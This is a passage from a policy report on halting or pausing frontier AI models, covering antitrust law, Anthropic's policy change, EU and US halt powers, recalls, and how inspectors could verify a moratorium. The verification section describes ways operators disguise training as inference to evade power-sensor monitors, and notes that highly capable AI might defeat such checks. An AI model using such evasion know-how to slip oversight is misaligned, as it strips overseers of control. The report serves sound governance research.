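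The existing ways for developers to get assurance that a joint pause is legal are slow or do not fit. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent and limited in time. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months, whereas the Fable 5 halt lasted 19 days. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. They began considering new ones in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

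Two Democrats and two Republicans proposed a more direct solution on 23 July 2026, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, an announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, including systems already in use. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not have to wait for approval.

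To claim this protection if somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. Evidence that one of them also hoped to protect its market share could therefore weaken their case. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. Flattery, false statements and bad answers to people in a mental health crisis are not on the list, so developers who agreed to suspend chatbots over one of those faults would normally get no protection. The public might not learn of an agreement, because the bill would keep the notices confidential.

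### Anthropic's change of policy in February

Many people believed Anthropic had promised to stop whether or not other developers did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

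Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strongest security measures, including defences against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic's old promise of strict safeguards was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, point out that from its second version the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now commits to less by default and promises more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

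Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out those conditions. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If its competitors have all made such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will also delay both, if necessary, until it can do the same. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

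This change matters a good deal in a stag hunt. A company that stops unless others continue gives its rivals a reason to trust it. Anthropic's new rule is to continue until others stop, which leaves someone else to go first. If every developer adopted it, none would stop, even if all were willing to.

Anthropic replies that a lone pause could make the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund largely accept this. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that retaining the promise to pause while relying on its escape clause would have tempted the company to understate risks. They are mainly concerned that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies might weaken theirs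 without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside its own change.

### The June call and the charge of self-interest

In Anthropic's essay of 4 June, Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a slowdown, but only in development. They thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others.

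Many critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Only days earlier, it had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller said a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in sales to businesses. Another analyst, Rob Enderle, thought the company was advertising its abilities to investors. David Sacks had earlier accused it of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules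 that would burden its competitors more than itself.

These are fair reasons for suspicion. Anthropic also gave up nothing by making the offer, because it depended on a verification system that did not exist. But a company can benefit from a joint pause and still be right that the pause would reduce risk. In both games, developers would want a joint stop out of self-interest, since each gets 3 instead of 1. Felstead also notes that Anthropic was offering to halt work on its most lucrative products, which is an odd thing to tell investors who are paying for growth.

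Mueller's point about the lead also implies that if a freeze would preserve the current ranking, lower-ranked companies have a reason to refuse it. The more they believe they can catch up, the closer their situation is to a prisoner's dilemma.

Some of those companies' senior staff nevertheless supported the idea the next month. The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, gathered more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

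The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their request was therefore about development, and they did not want any model withdrawn from use or development slowed yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

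The statement is good evidence against the claim that only Anthropic would gain from a slowdown, because OpenAI and Meta had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's lead. It is weaker evidence against the broader suspicion that established companies would all gain if newcomers and free open-weight models also had to slow down. It also shows more about senior staff than about companies as a whole, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop anything. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn profiles, in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, was notably absent.

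### September's calls and Trump's refusal

The requests became more urgent in September. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers in a letter to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to let safety research catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, supported it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. In June, Giansiracusa had cited Musk as the rival who would never slow down. Musk's support is some evidence against that prediction, though agreeing with a proposal is much easier than acting on it.

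All of this again concerned development, so even a slowdown that every company joined would have left the models already in use running, with whatever faults they had.

President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that he sees AI mainly as a contest with China. The economic stakes may matter too, since Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

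Later that month Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). His reason was that the country was far ahead of China and would stay there. OpenAI had just paused some of its training for the second time in three months, but the pause did not bind its rivals.

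Trump was refusing to slow AI development, although his administration had forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The two positions are compatible if officials see a faulty product as a security risk and the development of new models as the source of the country's lead. This policy leaves developers who want a joint slowdown without a legal requirement to pause, the only version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that carries no antitrust risk. A company that wanted to do as the state lawmakers asked would have to choose between a voluntary pause that its rivals could ignore and an agreement that its lawyers might well advise against.

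## Legal powers to order a halt

No government can yet make every AI developer stop at once, but several can order a single system out of use, and legislators have proposed stronger powers. Such a power has to stop a dangerous system quickly without letting officials switch off any product they dislike. It needs five parts:

- a trigger, meaning the facts an official must establish before acting;
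- a defined scope, so that the developer knows which models, functions and users the order covers;
- a procedure that settles who decides, on what evidence and how fast;
- an appeal to someone other than the official who gave the order;
- a route back, meaning written conditions for the system's return.

An order that takes effect within hours leaves the developer no time to argue its case first. Legislators can therefore make such orders provisional, so that they lapse unless officials later prove they were justified.

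### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives national authorities the power to halt most AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment tools. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has that power over general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products.

Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national authority evaluates a system's compliance with the Act when it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. If the operator does not obey the order in time, the authority must restrict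 or ban the system in its own country and notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified.

The Article 79 procedure has a clear trigger, applies to a named system and gives the operator a right to be heard. It is weakest on how a ban ends. An operator that brings its system into compliance can presumably offer it again, but the article sets no test for this and no date on which a provisional ban lapses.

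An authority also cannot use Article 79 against a dangerous system unless the system breaks one of the Act's rules. The European Commission's *Article 82* partly fills that gap for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, policing and public benefits. If such a system obeys every rule but is still dangerous, the authority can require the operator to remove the danger by whatever means work. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers of high-risk systems to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules. If the system also endangers people, the provider must investigate the causes.

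Much of this has no effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

| Provision | Who acts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The provider | Starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
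| Article 79 | National authority | Applies since 2 August 2026, but for now only to banned systems and breaches of transparency rules |
| Article 82 | National authority | Applies on paper, but has nothing to act on until the high-risk rules start |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

The dates for Articles 20 and 79 come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* and *Article 79*. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, the national procedure covers high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that break the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI. Articles 79 and 82 are limited because the high-risk rules have been postponed, and an authority cannot find that a system breaks rules that do not apply yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*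 postpones even the section that defines which systems are high-risk.

Systems already in use have even longer before the high-risk rules apply. Suppose a tax authority starts using a fraud-scoring algorithm like the Dutch one before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design. The rules would not apply to it until August 2030, although privacy law might stop it sooner, as it stopped ChatGPT in Italy. A private company's old system would stay exempt indefinitely unless the company significantly changed its design. This gives the company a reason to avoid a deep repair, which could bring the whole system under the Act.

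The European Commission's *Article 93* already lets the Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model meet its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, before the Commission acts.

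The Commission can request the withdrawal of a model on looser grounds than the mitigation of a risk. It can request mitigation only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. Withdrawal is more drastic, but Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court might apply the stricter condition to both.

Article 93 also allows a case to end without a halt. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. An offer to add a classifier like the one added to Fable 5 might be enough. But if the Commission has already had a model withdrawn, the article gives no conditions for the model's return.

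The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so by December it had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's obligations.

### Export controls in the United States

American law gives the government no general power to halt an unsafe AI model, which is probably why the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

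US export law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to other countries. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The Commerce Department can therefore require a licence for foreign users both inside the country and abroad, if using a model over the internet counts as receiving something the law controls. Whether it does is uncertain, because the user receives answers while the model stays on the developer's servers.

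If the step is valid, the controls apply broadly. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company could be exporting if a foreign employee uses an internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model. The company might not know which model the tool uses, since some software automatically switches to the newest one.

If officials fear that a hostile state will obtain a model's hacking abilities, barring foreign nationals from using the model is a crude but relevant precaution. It is a poor response to a safety fault, which does not depend on the user's nationality. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the June order did not require a general shutdown. An American criminal who knew the jailbreak could legally have kept using the models, while a French hospital would have lost a tool for checking its own software.

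The halt was meant to get the fault fixed, but the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have shut out some of the people working on the fix.

The order stopped all use only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider identifying which of their users are. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next order of this kind will leave a faulty model running for Americans. The extent of the halt would then depend on the developer's records, not on the fault.

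Of the five parts, the June order handled only scope well, because it named two models. Its trigger was a judgement about national security that officials did not have to publish. The procedure was a letter that took effect at once, and the route back was a second letter. A developer has little chance of a useful appeal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The developer would have to rely on narrower claims, such as that the department had violated the Constitution.

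### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but do not let officials order a halt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two bills before they became law and found that both would make developers explain how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models.

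Carnegie attributes this emphasis on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a proposed federal law, the Great American AI Act, would closely follow the state requirements.

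California's SB 53 can support a halt indirectly. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a developer that has promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions risks a fine if those conditions are met and it keeps the model deployed. But each developer decides what to promise about withdrawal. A developer that promises nothing cannot be fined for breaking such a promise, and the possibility of a fine is a reason to promise less.

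### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go further, though none was law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in when the government would intervene.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. Refusing approval disrupts less than ordering a halt later, because no customers rely on the model yet. However, approval before release does little about faults that appear only in use. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users had passed OpenAI's tests, and an official who saw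 the same results would probably have approved it.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would add an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft, which the sponsors released soon afterwards, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

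Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July 2026 version set out an emergency halt in unusual detail. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office describes a power with all five parts.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by its developer after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to find that the model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

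A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow that. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. A developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

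The two orders together would last 135 days. That is ample time for a new classifier like Fable 5's, but less than the roughly six months Anthropic took to go from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. If a repair required a new model, the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew the halt. If that finding failed, the old model would return unrepaired.

This procedure would have changed the dispute over Fable 5. The definition counts help with cyberweapons only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic would have argued that older models could do the same things, and the Secretary would have had to answer with evidence, probably including whatever the National Security Agency had found. Officials could not have avoided the hearing by using export controls on the same grounds, because the bill would make its own procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model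 over an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still have used export controls for a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

The high threshold protects developers from orders over minor faults, but it also excludes some serious ones. A chatbot that encouraged 100 people to kill themselves, in 100 separate conversations over a year, would not meet it, because no single incident would involve 50 people. The July version also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that figure but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could use this power against them.

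Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws.

### Bans on a single use

Legislators find it easier to stop one use of AI than to stop a model with many uses. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

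The ban on nudification apps describes a kind of image that people have no right to make. Legislators could therefore write it without understanding how the systems work, and an authority does not have to estimate a failure rate or decide how low a rate is acceptable. Legislators can also reasonably count the benefit that users lose as zero.

A general image generator is harder to deal with because most of its uses are lawful. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans the sale of such a product only if people can predictably use it to make the forbidden images without much technical work, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light. The law therefore halts an app built for abuse but lets a general product stay on sale if its mitigation is good enough. The Commission is taking comments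 until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that explain how the ban applies.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first day of its ban on AI nudification, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

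A count on the first day is a poor test of enforcement, since an authority that finds a breach can still give the operator up to 15 working days to comply. It is better evidence that the operators did not intend to stop voluntarily, because they had known the date since July. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. This may achieve more than pursuing each operator, because people often find the apps through app stores and search engines, and the three companies have European offices and a lot to lose.

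California's moratorium on chatbots in toys is another narrow halt that became law easily. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records a final vote of 74 to 1 in the State Assembly, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. A year earlier he had vetoed AB 1064, a much broader bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots, and signed a narrower one about transparency. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes aggressive lobbying by technology groups over the two bills. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) notes that AB 1064 had started out broader, with a ban on "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children.

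Two decisions by one governor are weak evidence for a general rule, and opinion about AI may have shifted between them. But AB 1064 would clearly have caused more disruption, because it would have affected services that many children already used, while few families owned a talking AI toy and few companies depended on selling one.

The toy ban's exact scope makes it easy to obey but also means that it prevents little of the wider harm. According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, the statute exempts smart speakers that do not form a lasting relationship with the user, and video game characters that talk only about the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm. The statute bars manufacturers from putting a companion chatbot inside a teddy bear, but it does not stop a child from talking to the same chatbot on a tablet.

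The president of Children Now, which supported the bill, said it would give California "time to get safety standards right", according to the California State Senate. The statute does not require anyone to write those standards before the ban expires.

### Recalls that require a remedy

Unlike a halt, an American vehicle recall obliges the manufacturer to remedy the fault but does not stop people from being exposed to it in the meantime. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the vehicles' owners. It must then repair the vehicles free of charge, replace them or refund the owners. If it denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear its arguments and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. Dealers may not sell a new vehicle with the defect until it is repaired, but existing owners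 can usually keep driving theirs.

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo delivered the fix as a software update, so the cars did not have to leave the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year, including several after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving, until it could show that the problem was solved, but Waymo declined.

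The district had a good case for the partial halt it requested. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day in a few places, while the possible harm was the death of a child. The earlier changes had also failed, which was a reason to doubt the next one. But recall law gave the district no power to require a halt.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had used both measures earlier that year. After one of its vehicles crashed in Las Vegas in April 2025, Zoox paused its driverless service, found the fault in the software, recalled 270 vehicles to correct it and resumed service. A law could require this sequence by keeping a system halted while the danger is serious and obliging the provider to fix it before it returns. Article 20 of the EU's AI Act will not require this even once it applies, because a provider can comply by disabling a system and leaving it off.

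Recall law would be harder to apply to language models. A developer can update its own service for every user within hours, but it may not know how to repair the fault. Replacement and refunds would then matter more. The developer could replace the model with an earlier version that lacks the fault, or withdraw it and refund subscribers, so customers would not keep paying for a product that might never return.

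Someone would also have to check that the remedy worked. In Austin, the school district knew that Waymo's first changes had failed because cameras on its school buses recorded the cars still driving past. People outside an AI company rarely have an independent record like this of what its model does.

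## Checking that everyone has stopped

Each party to a moratorium will want to know whether the others are obeying it. Most research on how to check this concerns development pauses, in which inspectors look for the training of new models. In a deployment moratorium, they have to look for inference, which needs much less equipment and can finish in seconds.

Training a large AI model takes far more chips than running it, which is called inference. At 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁵ operations occupies 10,000 chips for about 39 days. One server with eight such chips can hold a trained model with 100 billion parameters and answer many users at once. Scher and colleagues add that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much faster links between chips than inference does. Inference is therefore easier to spread over small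 sites, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes networks that already split a single request among computers in different places.

An inspector who discovers a forbidden training run two weeks after it starts can still stop it before the model is finished. But someone who wants a pathogen design from a banned model may need to run the model for only a few minutes, so an inspection the next day comes too late.

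Inspectors checking a development pause that permits inference must distinguish training from inference, but to enforce a moratorium on one model, they must distinguish its inference from that of permitted models. The banned and permitted models may even run on the same chip within the same minute.

A moratorium on deployment is in one respect easier to check than a moratorium on training, because a company can train a model in secret but cannot hide a service it sells to millions of people.

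### The objection from 2023

Soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the US government could not enforce such a moratorium because it lacked the staff and equipment to check compliance. Companies and universities would have to certify their own compliance, and it would be hard to list all those required to do so. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". The commentary contrasted data and computing power, which are easy to get and have many lawful uses, with the uranium and centrifuges used to make nuclear weapons, which are scarce and have few other uses.

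*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, gives the fullest reply in recent research. It covers only uses of thousands of advanced chips for several months, since computing power on that scale is not easy to get or hide. It describes six largely independent checks, all of which a violator would have to get past: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

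Baker and colleagues concede that operators could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Brookings was therefore right about what a government could have checked in 2023, but it underestimated how conspicuous the largest training runs are. Its objection is stronger against a deployment moratorium. The methods in the RAND paper could also cover a service running on thousands of chips, but an eight-chip server is far too small for them to cover.

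### What inspectors could check

The easiest check is for an inspector to open an ordinary account, send requests and compare the answers with those of the banned model. Anyone can do this today, and a simple version showed that nine of ten popular nudification sites were still online when the EU's ban began. But the result covers only what one account received at one moment. A company might offer the banned model under another name or use it for only some requests. If it used the model for 1% of requests, an inspector would need about 300 queries for a 95% chance of reaching it once, and would then have to recognise it from that one answer. A company that identified the inspector's account could give it a permitted model every time. The check would also miss any private use of the banned model.

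Cloud companies' records cover more users. They show who rented which chips and for how long. If the company also runs the model, they show who sent each request. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter requests and can link them to customer accounts. But OpenAI by default keeps its misuse-detection logs for only 30 days, Google keeps them for 60 or 90 depending on the model, and some customers have an agreement that nothing is kept. An auditor who arrived after four months might find little beyond billing records. If a customer had rented bare chips and loaded its own model, the bill would show the hours but probably not the model. A company with its own data centre would not appear in a cloud provider's records.

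*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes fuller records. Each AI company would log its computing work by user, chip type and time, and for inference also by model. It would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen designed this for slowing development, and they argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. With further measures, they think the error could be limited to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check how a company divides its computing power between research and customers, but not to check a ban on one model, because 6% of 100,000 chips is 6,000, enough for 750 eight-chip servers.

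Inspectors could also monitor the chips, for example with power sensors. When a chip trains a model, it regularly updates the model's parameters, and its power draw dips briefly with each update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power draw while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording.

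Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Even with no earlier examples of a disguise, the software caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four. For the fourth, which hid updates to a small part of the model among ordinary inference, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower.

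*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that records a chip's supply current while it does the work its operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. It needs no examples of cheating. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But when Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, it completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could cause the same failure by secretly training during the reference recording.

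Both experiments used a single chip, but meters may also work for whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips detected most disguised training runs within a day, which is fast enough to catch a run that lasts weeks before it ends.

A deployment moratorium needs sensors that can tell a banned model from a permitted one when both are answering questions, but these sensors make a different distinction. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson, whose experiments all used one small model design, tested whether a sensor can do this. Each model might have a recognisable pattern of power use, but somebody would have to show that it does and that the operator could not disguise it. Relying on the chip's own reports is no better, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could forge the figures.

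A record of network traffic comes closer to what is needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. An undeclared model serving outside customers would leave traffic that the operator could not account for. Inspectors would still need another way to decide whether the declared work was allowed. All these methods may also weaken as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI cannot defeat.

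Inspectors could already visit data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites nuclear inspections as a precedent but notes that visits take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An inspector could search the servers for the banned model's file. But a little further training would change every fingerprint of that file, so the inspector might have to run each model found and compare its behaviour with the banned model's.

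Even an inspector with good access may be unable to publish the evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely state its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. After an inspection like this, rivals would have to trust the inspector's conclusions without seeing most of the key evidence. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be well placed to notice staff privately using a halted model, but they would not have the same view of Anthropic's customers.

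Whistleblower programmes are simple and ready to use, according to Baker and colleagues, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a secret training run that 200 people know about has a 98% chance of exposure. For five people privately using a banned model, the chance is about 10%. In practice these chances are not independent, because employees influence one another and a government that wanted to hide a violation could frighten all of them into silence.

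### Controls that vendors already offer

Ansari studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen of them already have some commercial version. The table gives the ratings for the ways most relevant to a moratorium.

| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Usage records for each request | In commercial use |
| Identifying customers and limiting their access | In commercial use |
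| Restricting the regions where a model runs | In commercial use |
| Suspending customers and withdrawing models | In commercial use |
| Certificate from protected hardware showing which model ran | About two to three years away |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer | About five to ten years away |

A vendor that wants to obey a moratorium has the tools to do so. Anthropic's usage policy sets out steps for slowing, suspending and then ending a customer's access. OpenAI has a procedure for retiring models with advance notice. Google has procedures for granting and revoking access to certain advanced models on its cloud, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. But vendors have no way to prove to a distrustful outsider which model they are running. Google and Amazon have some of the protected hardware needed for certificates that would prove this, but none of the four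 companies offers such certificates with the models it sells.

Ansari also rated each of the 20 controls against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources. None was adequate against a state that runs models itself, and 17 were inadequate, mostly because such a state does not depend on a vendor's platform. The ratings are a rough guide, since they are one researcher's judgement and are based largely on what vendors say about their products. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed on five.

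### Defining what has to stop

Inspectors can only check a rule that defines what it forbids. Brookings raised this problem in 2023 when it asked how anyone would set a size limit for AI systems without creating loopholes. A deployment moratorium could define its scope by a model's name, its capabilities, its use or the computation used to train it.

Identifying a banned model by name is the clearest way to define it, but also the easiest to avoid. The June order named Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August, so a longer ban on only the named versions would not have covered the newest one. Whoever writes the ban can add "and any successor", but must then say how much a developer has to change a model before it no longer counts as a successor. Someone could also train a different model to imitate the banned one's answers.

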